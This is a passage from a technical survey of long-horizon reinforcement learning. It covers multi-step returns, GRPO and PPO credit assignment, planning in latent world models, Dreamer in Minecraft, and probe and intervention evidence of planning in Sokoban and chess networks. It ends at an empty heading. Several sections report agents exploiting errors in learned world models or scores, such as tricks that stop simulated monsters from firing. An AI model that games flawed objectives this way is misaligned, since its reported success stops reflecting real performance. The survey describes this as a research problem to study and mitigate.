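Multi-step returns are targets that include several recorded rewards. On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues used 25 or 50 steps. With a billion transitions, adding multi-step returns alone raised SAC+BC from 16% to 71% on the 20-button puzzle and from 16% to 36% on the larger puzzle.

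The cost is that a multi-step return includes whatever the recorded agent did next. If that agent made a good move and then a blunder, the target blames the good move for the blunder. One-step learning avoids this because it assumes the learner's own choice from the next state on. Xu and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the error at the start of a task with $H$ steps and targets of $n$ steps:

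$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{H}{n}L + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2H^2\bar A^2$$

Here $L$ is the average squared training error and $\bar A$ is the value that a recorded action loses on average compared with the learner's policy. The first term assumes that errors at different steps are nearly independent. If $H$ is 1,000 and $L$ is 1, one-step targets give an error of about 32. Ten-step targets reduce it to 13 if recorded actions lose 0.01 points on average, but increase it to 46 if they lose 0.05.

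Even rare mistakes in the data can make long targets unreliable. Xu and colleagues replaced 0.2% of the later actions in their lock data with wrong ones. Although about 88% of the 64-step segments still had no mistakes, the errors of 64-step learning rose sharply, while one-step learning was unaffected. Nidadala and Guthi proved that shortened segments can also hide the link between an action and its reward.

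Xu and colleagues propose a target whose length depends on the data. It continues through a recorded action only if the agent currently rates that action at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, their agents reached 74% success, compared with 49% for agents trained with fixed 8-step targets. About 77% of the targets still covered only one step, and none covered more than six, so the benefit came mostly from choosing which targets to extend. The method depends on the agent's ranking of actions, which may be wrong.

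### Sub-goals and SHARSA

SAC+BC stayed at 0% on the eight-cube task even with multi-step returns. Park and colleagues suggest that long horizons also make the policy itself hard to learn. Even with correct values, a network has to learn which small arm movement suits each combination of current state and distant goal. A sub-goal splits this job between two networks, one that proposes a state to reach soon and another that produces the movements that lead there.

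The SHARSA method combines sub-goals with multi-step returns. One network learns from the data which states tend to come 25 or 50 steps later on the way to a goal, and a second learns to imitate the movements in between. To act, SHARSA samples 32 sub-goals, scores them with a value function and passes the highest-scoring one to the second network. A variant, double SHARSA, also samples 32 movements and chooses among them by value.

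| Method, trained on a billion transitions | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IQL | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| CRL | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| SAC+BC with multi-step returns | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Imitation with sub-goals | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |
| Double SHARSA | 16% | 98% | 72% |

Better values were the main need on the puzzles, and sub-goals on the cubes. Imitation with sub-goals, which learned no values, did slightly better than SHARSA on the cubes. More data didn't reliably help SHARSA, whose score on the cubes fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion. It reached the easiest cube goal almost every time but hardly ever reached the other four. On the larger puzzle, no method reached the fifth goal.

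SHARSA meets the causal test for planning in a minimal way, although Park and colleagues present it as a method without a planner. The sub-goal it chooses determines its next movement, but that sub-goal is a single imagined future state instead of a sequence of steps.

SHARSA's sub-goals also have limitations. The network proposes only states like those in the data, and the method assumes that recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. It also has only two levels. These shorten the chain of estimates, but a task ten times as long would still need ten times as many sub-goals.

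### Limits of the robot experiments

These experiments are strong evidence that more data alone doesn't fix poor long-range values, because Park and colleagues removed so many other difficulties. For the same reason, the scores provide little evidence about robots that rely on cameras or learn from patchy data. The scripts covered the simulated tasks far more thoroughly than most real records would.

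An agent that learns only from records also can't discover that it overrates an action by trying it. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents averaged 40% success after a million training steps on recorded data, and 74% after another million steps that included their own practice. The experiments included only one of the scaling study's four tasks, the giant humanoid maze, where success rose from 10% to 28%. They therefore don't show how much practice would have helped with the eight cubes or the button puzzles.

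Park and colleagues left model-based methods for later work. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods with up to 100 million transitions. Long rollouts in a learned model reduce the need for bootstrapping, but each predicted step adds an error. Their model therefore predicts the result of a block of actions at once. With blocks of ten, a rollout of 100 steps needs ten predictions instead of a hundred. The method did best among the offline model-based methods in their comparison, so the failures of standard value learning don't rule out learning from long records. The model predicts a single outcome for each block, which suits these simulators but might not suit a more random environment.

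### One reward for a whole episode

Developers often train language-model agents without a learned value function, so errors cannot build up through value estimates. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and a program scores each final result. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. In the simplest version, the credit for each action is the attempt's reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for a successful attempt and −0.25 for a failed one. Training then makes actions with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely.

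The main alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each situation. According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), leaving out the critic saves about half the memory. It also removes the critic's bias, because credit then comes from real results instead of the critic's estimates.

GRPO loses information about which action mattered. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this credit-assignment problem as a basic bottleneck for agents on long tasks. Suppose an agent types 30 commands to repair a program, and the repair fails because the twelfth deletes a necessary file. GRPO penalises all 30 equally. Over many attempts, it should still favour the useful commands, because they also appear in successful attempts. But each extra command adds random variation to the update, even if it is a routine command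 that doesn't affect the result, as *Drowning in Routine* (2026) points out. If all the attempts fail, the agent learns nothing from them.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) proved in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that this noise grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, if the final reward stays between 0 and 1 and some further conditions hold. They then measured the ratio of the noise to the useful part of the update in two simulated control tasks. When episodes lengthened 40-fold, from 5 to 200 actions, this ratio grew 41-fold in one task and 28-fold in the other. An agent without a critic therefore needs many more attempts per update as episodes lengthen.

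### When a learned critic helps

A critic can give each action its own credit. If it estimates a 20% chance of success before a command and a 90% chance after it, the command can get a credit of 0.7, even if a later mistake ruins the attempt. This helps only if the critic's estimates are accurate, and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates is also why one-step learning failed on the lock.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In the longest language tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, and its reward depended on hidden tests. With 128 or 512 attempts per update, agents with a critic scored up to 5.9 percentage points higher than those without one. With 2,048 attempts, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

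Which method needed less computation also depended on the number of attempts. An agent with a critic and 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO reached the same level with 18–29% less computation.

More attempts average out the noise in GRPO but don't remove the systematic errors in PPO's critic. That explains why GRPO eventually overtook PPO in six of seven settings when PPO relied heavily on bootstrapping. When PPO bootstrapped only lightly, GRPO usually just caught up or stayed behind. In the control tasks, a critic without bootstrapping did about as well as one with a little. The critic without bootstrapping only predicted the final result from each situation, and training used that prediction to credit the agent for doing better than expected. A value function can therefore be useful over a long horizon without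 a long chain of estimates.

On one of the control tasks, GRPO needed more attempts per update to overtake the heavily bootstrapped critic as episodes got longer. It needed 4 attempts when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200.

Some newer methods estimate the credit for single steps without a critic, by comparing attempts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, note that such estimates can be unreliable because the result also depends on later actions and chance. Their method gives a step's own credit less weight when the choice of action explains less of the variation in results. If it explains a quarter, the weight is about a quarter. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead balances step and episode credit according to how improbable the model's own response was. Both papers report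 higher success than the methods they used for comparison, on tasks including simulated household tasks and online shopping. *VETTA* (2026) keeps a critic, but a smaller one, which estimates values for both whole turns and single pieces of text.

The study by Wei and colleagues has the clearest comparison of costs, but its result for long language tasks comes from only one training run per setting. Its critic also saw the grading tests and the desired final state, which were hidden from the agent. Developers may not have this information when training other agents, and a critic without it might assign credit less accurately. The cost estimates also leave out the processors that ran the agents' commands. Including them would shrink GRPO's percentage saving at 2,048 attempts, where both methods run the same number of episodes. It would hardly change the critic's advantage at 128 attempts, where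 training with the critic takes only a quarter as many episodes as GRPO.

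## Experiments on planning inside learned world models

An agent doesn't need a learned value function if it can predict the results of its actions and compare them with a picture of its goal. This avoids the errors that can build up when value estimates are based on other value estimates. But the agent still has to score the predicted outcomes, and in several recent experiments the scoring failed before the predictions did.

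### Planning by sampling action sequences

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small world model on recorded images and actions, without rewards. An encoder turns each image into a latent state of 192 numbers, and a predictor estimates the next latent state from the current one and an action. If the model were trained only to predict accurately, the encoder could succeed by giving every image the same latent state. A second training objective prevents this by spreading the latent states out in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

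After training, the model stays fixed. The agent receives a picture of its goal and, in the usual settings, plans as follows:

1. It encodes the present image and the goal image.
2. It samples 300 random sequences of five action blocks. Each block lasts five steps, so a sequence covers 25 steps.
3. For each sequence, it predicts the latent state after the first block, uses that prediction to predict the next one, and so on.
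4. It scores each sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the goal's latent state.
5. It keeps the 30 sequences that end nearest the goal, and samples 300 new ones with a similar average and spread.
6. After 30 rounds, it carries out the resulting plan, looks at a new image and starts again.

This is the cross-entropy method. If most of the 30 best sequences begin with a move to the right, most of the new sequences will too. One plan takes 9,000 imagined sequences and 45,000 predictions, but because the latent states are so small, planning takes less than a second, according to Maes and colleagues. Unlike MuZero's search, the method doesn't require a list of possible moves or learned values. It passes the causal test for planning by design, because the imagined outcomes determine what the agent does.

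### Loopholes in imagined worlds

A search through a learned model can also find actions that work only because the model is wrong. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a shooting game in which it had to dodge fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but these didn't work in the real game. Adding randomness to the model made such flaws harder to exploit.

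As another remedy, Michael Janner and colleagues proposed in 2019 to start each rollout from a real recorded state and stop it after a few steps. This gives the errors that the simulation lemma describes fewer steps to accumulate.

LeWorldModel's planner is similarly cautious. It simulates 25 steps, acts, and then observes the environment again. But short rollouts make the score more important. If the goal is 100 steps away, few or none of the simulated sequences reach it, so the score has to measure which sequence ends in the best position after 25 steps. A value function would normally do this, but LeWorldModel uses distance in latent space instead.

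### Two rooms and a door

In a test environment called TwoRoom, a dot has to move between two rooms through a door in the dividing wall. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) studied a retrained copy of LeWorldModel on this task. The agent reached 47 of 50 goals (94%) that lay 25 steps ahead in the recorded data. It reached only 13 of 50 (26%) that lay 100 steps ahead, although it had 150 steps to reach them instead of 50.

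The obvious explanation would be that prediction errors accumulate. To test this, Singh gave the model recorded actions and compared each latent state it predicted with the latent state of the real image. The table shows the model's error as a share of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| Steps imagined | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6% |
| 25 | 9.0% |
| 50 | 15.2% |
| 75 | 18.9% |

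The predictions were still informative at 75 steps, three times as far as the planner looks. They might be worse for the unusual action sequences that a planner samples, as He and colleagues found for MuZero's model. But the score gave out much sooner. Singh compared 7,140 pairs of positions:

| True distance between positions | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
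| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance hardly rises once the dot is more than 80 units from the goal, and it begins to fall past about 120. A planner that minimises latent distance therefore scores positions 80 and 200 units from the goal almost equally, and may even score the further one as better. In 26 of the 37 failed attempts at distant goals, the dot ended up further from the goal than it had started.

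Singh doesn't explain why latent distance levels off, but a calculation in *Beyond a Single Latent Space* by Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) suggests a reason. Two unrelated points from a 192-dimensional standard Gaussian are about 19.6 apart on average. Once two positions are more than about 40 units apart, their latent states are therefore about as far apart as those of two unrelated images.

The latent states still contain the information the planner needs. A linear formula could estimate the dot's position from them with an average error of 1.7 units. The distance score doesn't capture this information well because it weights all 192 numbers equally, and many have little to do with distance.

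### Counting steps instead of measuring distance

Singh then replaced the score and left the encoder and predictor unchanged. The first replacement was the straight-line distance between the positions decoded from the imagined state and the goal. This raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. The second used a small network trained to predict how many steps lay between two frames of the same recorded episode. With this score, the agent reached 98% of the goals (49 of 50). It still reached 92% when limited to 50 steps per goal.

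The network's score tracked straight-line distance less closely than the decoded positions did, but it led to better plans because the wall makes straight-line distance misleading. Suppose the dot is right next to the wall and the goal is just behind it. Every route to the goal begins by moving away from it, towards the door. A planner that minimises straight-line distance favours staying at the wall unless it can find a plan that gets all the way through the door within 25 steps. A planner that minimises the number of steps left favours moving towards the door, because doing so reduces that number.

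Singh checked this by comparing pairs of positions that were similar straight-line distances apart. When the wall separated the two positions, the learned score was on average 24% higher, but the original latent distance was 4% lower.

The number of steps left is the same value function as in the combination lock, with the sign reversed. Singh's network learned these values directly from recorded episodes, without bootstrapping. They reflect how long the recorded behaviour took, which may be longer than necessary, but planning only requires that they rank outcomes correctly. Like MuZero, the repaired agent searches a short way ahead and uses a learned value to estimate what follows.

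### Why the learned score failed on another model

Singh got different results with the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. Planning with the original score reached 14% of the distant goals, compared with 70% using decoded positions and only 34% using the learned score.

The released predictor's error on a single prediction was about three and a half times that of the retrained copy. This matters because the scoring network had learned from real images, while the planner used it on imagined states. The scoring network's average error was 74% larger on imagined states than on real ones with the released predictor, and the difference was 3% with the retrained copy.

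Singh then trained the scoring network on imagined states as well, which reduced the difference to 11%. The 34% success rate comes from this improved network, so the difference in average error can't fully explain the failure. The improved network's average error on imagined states was 8.2 steps, compared with 12.9 for the network that had reached 98% of goals with the retrained copy.

Singh argues that the network extrapolates badly when imagined states drift away from those of real images. The search probably makes this worse. The network was trained on states imagined from recorded actions, but the planner picks whichever of 9,000 sequences gets the lowest score. It may therefore find the few imagined states for which the network's estimate is far too low, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent found the movements that stopped the monsters from firing. A linear formula's output changes at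 a constant rate as the state changes, so the search has fewer such errors to exploit.

### How far away the goals were

The distant goals were 100 steps ahead in the recording, but the repaired agent typically needed only 24 to 49 steps to reach them. According to a companion paper, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026), no recorded episode has more than 101 frames, so a goal 100 steps ahead can only be the last frame of an episode that reached this limit. In all but 91 of those 6,056 episodes, the program that generated the data had run out of time before reaching its own target.

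The repaired agent therefore needed only one or two rounds of planning. The experiment shows convincingly that a bad score can ruin performance even on a task this short. But it doesn't support Singh's broader claim that planning no longer depends on the horizon, because the agent never faced a goal hundreds of steps away by the shortest route.

Success rates also depend heavily on how the tester sets the goals. With the released weights, Singh measured 84% success using the settings in the LeWorldModel code, close to the published figure of about 87%. Using the settings in the paper's appendix, Singh measured 14%.

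Both papers are preprints by a single independent researcher. They cover one toy environment, with one training run per model and usually 50 attempts per condition. A jump from 13 successes to 49 is too large to be luck in the choice of attempts, but another training run might produce a model with a different weakness.

Singh also compared four trained models and found that those whose latent distance tracked true distance better reached a larger share of distant goals. Several training settings differed between these models, so the cause is uncertain. Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to long-range success. Of the three models with a measured error, the most accurate reached 26% of distant goals, the next 14%, and the least accurate 80%. These figures don't quite support Singh's claim that success fell as predictions became more accurate.

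### Longer steps

Other researchers have tried to extend the planner's range by changing what it predicts or aims for. A condition from Zhao and colleagues helps in judging whether the predictions or the score held the planner back. Suppose two plans would really end at latent distances $c_1$ and $c_2$ from the goal, with $c_1$ smaller, and the model's predictions of their final states are off by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$. The planner is certain to rank the plans correctly if

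$$c_2 - c_1 > \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

A planner is more likely to rank plans wrongly when its predictions are poor or when the score changes little from one plan to another. In TwoRoom, the average latent distance to the goal rises by 3.8 between the nearest positions and those 40–60 units away, but by only 0.9 between those and positions 80–100 units away. Prediction errors that are harmless near the goal can therefore reverse the ranking farther away.

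Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Next Step* that the main problem is the accumulation of prediction errors. Their model learns to predict the result of one to five action blocks with a single prediction, so a plan needs fewer predictions. It keeps LeWorldModel's distance score. For goals 100 steps ahead, the success rate rose from 36% to 68% in TwoRoom, from 42% to 50% on a task with a robot arm and a cube, and from 8% to 12% on Push-T, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

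These figures make the method look better than it is, because Du and colleagues picked the best of several planning variants for each task and distance after seeing the results. The variant that reached 68% in TwoRoom did worse than LeWorldModel on the other two tasks at the same distance.

Another variant predicted the result of the whole 25-step plan in a single prediction, so errors couldn't accumulate within a plan. It reached 62% in TwoRoom but 8% on Push-T, where LeWorldModel also scored 8%. Accumulated error is therefore unlikely to be the main problem on Push-T. It may have contributed in TwoRoom, but the new training also changed the encoder, so part of the improvement could come from more useful latent distances.

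### Nearer targets

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model unchanged and gave the planner a target nearer than the final goal. They linked each recorded frame to the next one in its episode, and to frames from other episodes with very similar latent states. The agent finds the frames closest to its current position and to its goal, and computes the shortest path between them. It then aims for a frame usually six links along the path, and repeats the process after acting. The planner scores each plan by its closest approach to this target, so the agent can pass through without stopping.

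In a medium-sized maze with goals 200 steps away, planning toward a nearer target with a new scoring rule raised success from 13% to 85%. Almost all of the gain came from the nearer target. Success also reached 85% with the nearer target and the original scoring rule, but was only 9% with the distant goal and the new scoring rule. Using plans twice as long and more than three times as many samples to search for the distant goal raised success to only 28%.

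The team also measured how often latent distance correctly identifies which of two neighbouring positions is closer to the goal. In this maze, it was right 99% of the time one link from the goal but only 59% six links away, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing raw pixels gave a similar decline, so the problem seems to come from comparing whole images and not from LeWorldModel's encoder alone.

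The strongest evidence against the score comes from simulated robot-arm tasks in which Sakib and colleagues replaced another world model's predictions with the exact simulator. Even with perfect predictions, the planner succeeded in none of 72 attempts at moving objects. Putting the robot's hand 5 cm out of place raised the score 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object off target, so the planner matched the arm's pose and left the object off target. It succeeded in 65 of the 72 attempts when it used the same score but aimed for a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration. If the arm follows the recorded poses closely, it also moves the object.

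A world model still has to predict accurately over short distances. In the medium maze, two other world models given the same nearer targets succeeded only 4% and 20% of the time, because they couldn't reliably reach even a target six links away.

The method also depends on recordings that cover the route. With only 1% of the episodes, it still reached 63% success in the medium maze. But when the team removed the links between episodes, success fell from 86% to 6%. The method thus finds the long-range route by searching recorded experience, and uses the world model only to plan the short stretches. It also needs different settings for navigation and for pushing objects. The pushing settings raised success on Push-T from 30% to 71% for goals 150 steps away, but reached only 13% in a large maze where the navigation settings had reached 87%.

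### Two levels

Zhao and colleagues trained a second latent space and a second predictor that works in longer steps. The upper level plans a series of sub-goals, and the lower level looks for actions that lead to them. Near the end, the lower level aims for the final goal directly.

Across five tasks with goals 100 steps ahead, the two-level model averaged 69.5%, compared with 38.6% for LeWorldModel. The scores of the best other method on each task average 61.4%. In TwoRoom, the closest competitor was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that the team used to steer the dot. It scored 90%, compared with 92.5% for the two-level model.

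Further tests in TwoRoom suggest that both the score and the predictions affect success. When the upper level used the lower level's latent states instead of learning its own space, success fell from 93% to 41%. Training both predictors only one step ahead, instead of on longer chains of their own predictions, reduced success from 92% to 48%. This second drop may reflect changes in the score as well as worse predictions, because training on longer chains also reshapes the latent spaces and so changes the distances between states. In another test, a change that made the upper level's actions easier to search raised success from 81% to 93.5%, even though the prediction error increased.

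The table compares each method with LeWorldModel as tested by the same team. The teams used different time limits and goals, so only the change within each cell is meaningful.

| Study | What changed | TwoRoom | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Score | 26% to 98% (100 steps) | Not tested |
| Du and colleagues | Length of predictions | 36% to 68% (100 steps) | 8% to 12% (100 steps) |
| Sakib and colleagues | Target | 31% to 93% (75 steps) | 5% to 71% (150 steps) |
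| Zhao and colleagues | Two levels | 27% to 92.5% (100 steps) | 20% to 41% (100 steps) |

The evidence that the score is at fault is stronger than the evidence that the predictions are. The first and third studies kept the model fixed and changed only the planner's target or how it scored outcomes. The other two retrained the model, which could affect both predictions and distances. But a better score isn't enough if the predictor is poor, as with the two models that failed in the medium maze.

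### Practice in an imagined Minecraft

The Dreamer agents use a world model for background planning, as Dyna does. They learn a policy and a value function from imagined practice and then act without looking ahead.

The best-known results come from Minecraft, a game in which players must gather materials and make a series of tools before they can mine a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, which learned from its own play in the real game and from imagined practice. Every agent in the Minecraft experiment found diamonds within 100 million game steps, without learning from human recordings. Real play also protects such an agent from relying on loopholes in its world model, because it can find out that a trick fails outside the model.

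Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to predict the video from the players' actions, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved by practicing inside its learned world model.

Several features of the training limit the damage from model errors. The imagined rollouts start from recorded situations, and a value function estimates the rewards that come after a rollout ends. A penalty keeps the policy close to the players' behaviour, where the model should be most reliable. The team also trained the model's video predictions on ordinary play, without extra clips of successes, which would have made the predictions too optimistic.

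In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. Hafner and colleagues describe it as the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a model already trained on far more data, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and found no diamonds. Dreamer 4 also did better with imagined practice than when it only imitated the players, especially at the harder stages.

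The team tested Dreamer 4's world model separately by asking a person to play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. That earlier model tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4's model also has weaknesses. It can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

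During the test, Dreamer 4 was prompted with sub-tasks in a fixed sequence chosen by its designers, so it didn't have to work out the order of the tools. Its learned values could hardly have supplied that order. With a discount factor of 0.997 and 20 actions per second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its full amount, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing.

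## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

MuZero and LeWorldModel plan because their designers wrote a search procedure for them. Many other agents consist only of a network that turns observations into actions, with no separate model or search. Such a network may encode a world model without using it to plan, so researchers read the network's internal activity and then change that activity to see how the network chooses actions.

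### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a network's internal activity. To train one, a researcher runs the network in thousands of situations, records its activity, and labels each record with the fact, such as whether the agent later turned left. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts the fact correctly in new situations, the activity contains that information in an easily readable form.

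Finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs the series 0, 2, 4, 6... A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, but continuing the series takes no planning. A large probe may also compute the answer itself from a description of the situation. Researchers therefore keep probes small and compare them with probes that are given only the raw input or the activity of an untrained network.

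In an intervention, researchers change a network's activity and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Activation patching replaces part of the activity with activity from a run on a different input. Steering adds a pattern that represents a concept, such as "go left". Researchers can use either method to apply the causal test for planning. Interventions need controls too, because almost any large disturbance makes a network perform worse.

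### A Sokoban agent that behaves like a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a policy and a value function but no model of the game. The network keeps memory from one step to the next and repeats the same internal calculation several times before each move.

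Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new layouts, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, their agent solved 99% of new levels, while two networks with structures designed for planning solved 84% and 56%. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, measured this gain at 4.7% when the network processes the first screen ten times.

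These results don't settle what the network computes. A standard image-recognition network solved 96% of the levels, which means that much of the skill doesn't depend on the special design. Extra time could also help a network that recognises patterns slowly.

### Reading and changing the agent's plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same type. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square, so they trained linear probes for two concepts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each concept had five possible values, the four directions and "never again".

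Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stores for a square. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. It is hard to infer a route from a single square of the board, so the network must have brought in information from elsewhere. The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing.

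To watch these routes form, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra rounds of internal calculation. During these rounds, the arrows came to predict its later actions more accurately. In the examples they examined, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, which looks for a path from both ends until the two parts meet. In some levels, the agent first formed a direct route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

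The interventions used levels where the agent normally took a short route but could also take a long one. Bush and colleagues added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route. They also modified the square where the long route began, adding the probe's pattern for a direction. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

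| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also often sent the agent the long way, but the probe patterns did better in every comparison. The random patterns' success rates varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain for some layers. The probe patterns marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. Because the researchers blocked the short route at every step, the test doesn't show that an edited plan would last on its own.

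Bush and colleagues also found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time at about the point in training when the probes became accurate. This is weaker evidence, since both changes could result from the agent getting better at the game. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) estimated that the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the extra time for those.

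### How the circuit builds a route

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network stores 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. They identified 59 of these as path channels. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold moves that come much later, so the network can store two directions for a square that two boxes will cross at different times.

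Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

The network builds a route in stages:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent place the first pieces of a route next to them.
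2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, usually straight ahead but sometimes round a corner. They work forward from boxes and backward from targets.
3. A wall puts negative numbers at the end of a blocked route. The same filters pass these back along the route and erase it, so an alternative can grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the direction with the higher number suppresses the others.

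Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last stage on a level with two equally good routes, one that went down first and one that went right first. Normally, one route soon became inactive. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active.

The circuit also explains why probes can mislead. The researchers could make the agent take a different action 53% of the time by changing the channels that store its own route, compared with 21% when they used a probe for the same concept. The probe also gave weight to channels that were correlated with the route but did not store it.

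The numbers in the path channels behave partly like action values, since information about good and bad outcomes travels back along a route. But they don't include the 0.1-point penalty the agent received for each step in training. The agent tends to prefer short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress competing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. An agent can therefore appear to weigh distance against reward even when no number inside it represents a penalty for distance.

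Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main parts in four other copies that they trained separately. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a Pacman-like maze game. However, Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well, because each square of the board has its own place in the network and every move affects only nearby squares.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

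Leela Chess Zero is a leading chess program that normally searches much as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, with the search removed. This network chooses each move in a single pass through 15 layers, yet it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to take it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on another square. The checkmate is the third move, counting each player's moves separately. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on information about the square where the third move lands.

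For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. Leela stores separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy the activity for one square from the changed board into the run on the original board. Copying the activity for the square where the third move would land made the correct first move much less likely. In layer 10, the average effect was equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

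The chess network Leela has 360 attention heads, components that move information between squares. One of them often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this single connection had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in the probability Leela gives the correct move. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

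Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, which should hide what the piece could do from there. In 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the effect was again at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

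These effects come from positions that favour look-ahead. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, compared with 47% before selection. The results were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Leela also learned from searches by an earlier version, so its training rewarded it for reproducing the results of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares that line with others.

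Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several possible lines. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed there or been overridden. The paper concludes that a network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism in a network therefore doesn't show that its next move will follow the plan.

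### Rhymes chosen in advance

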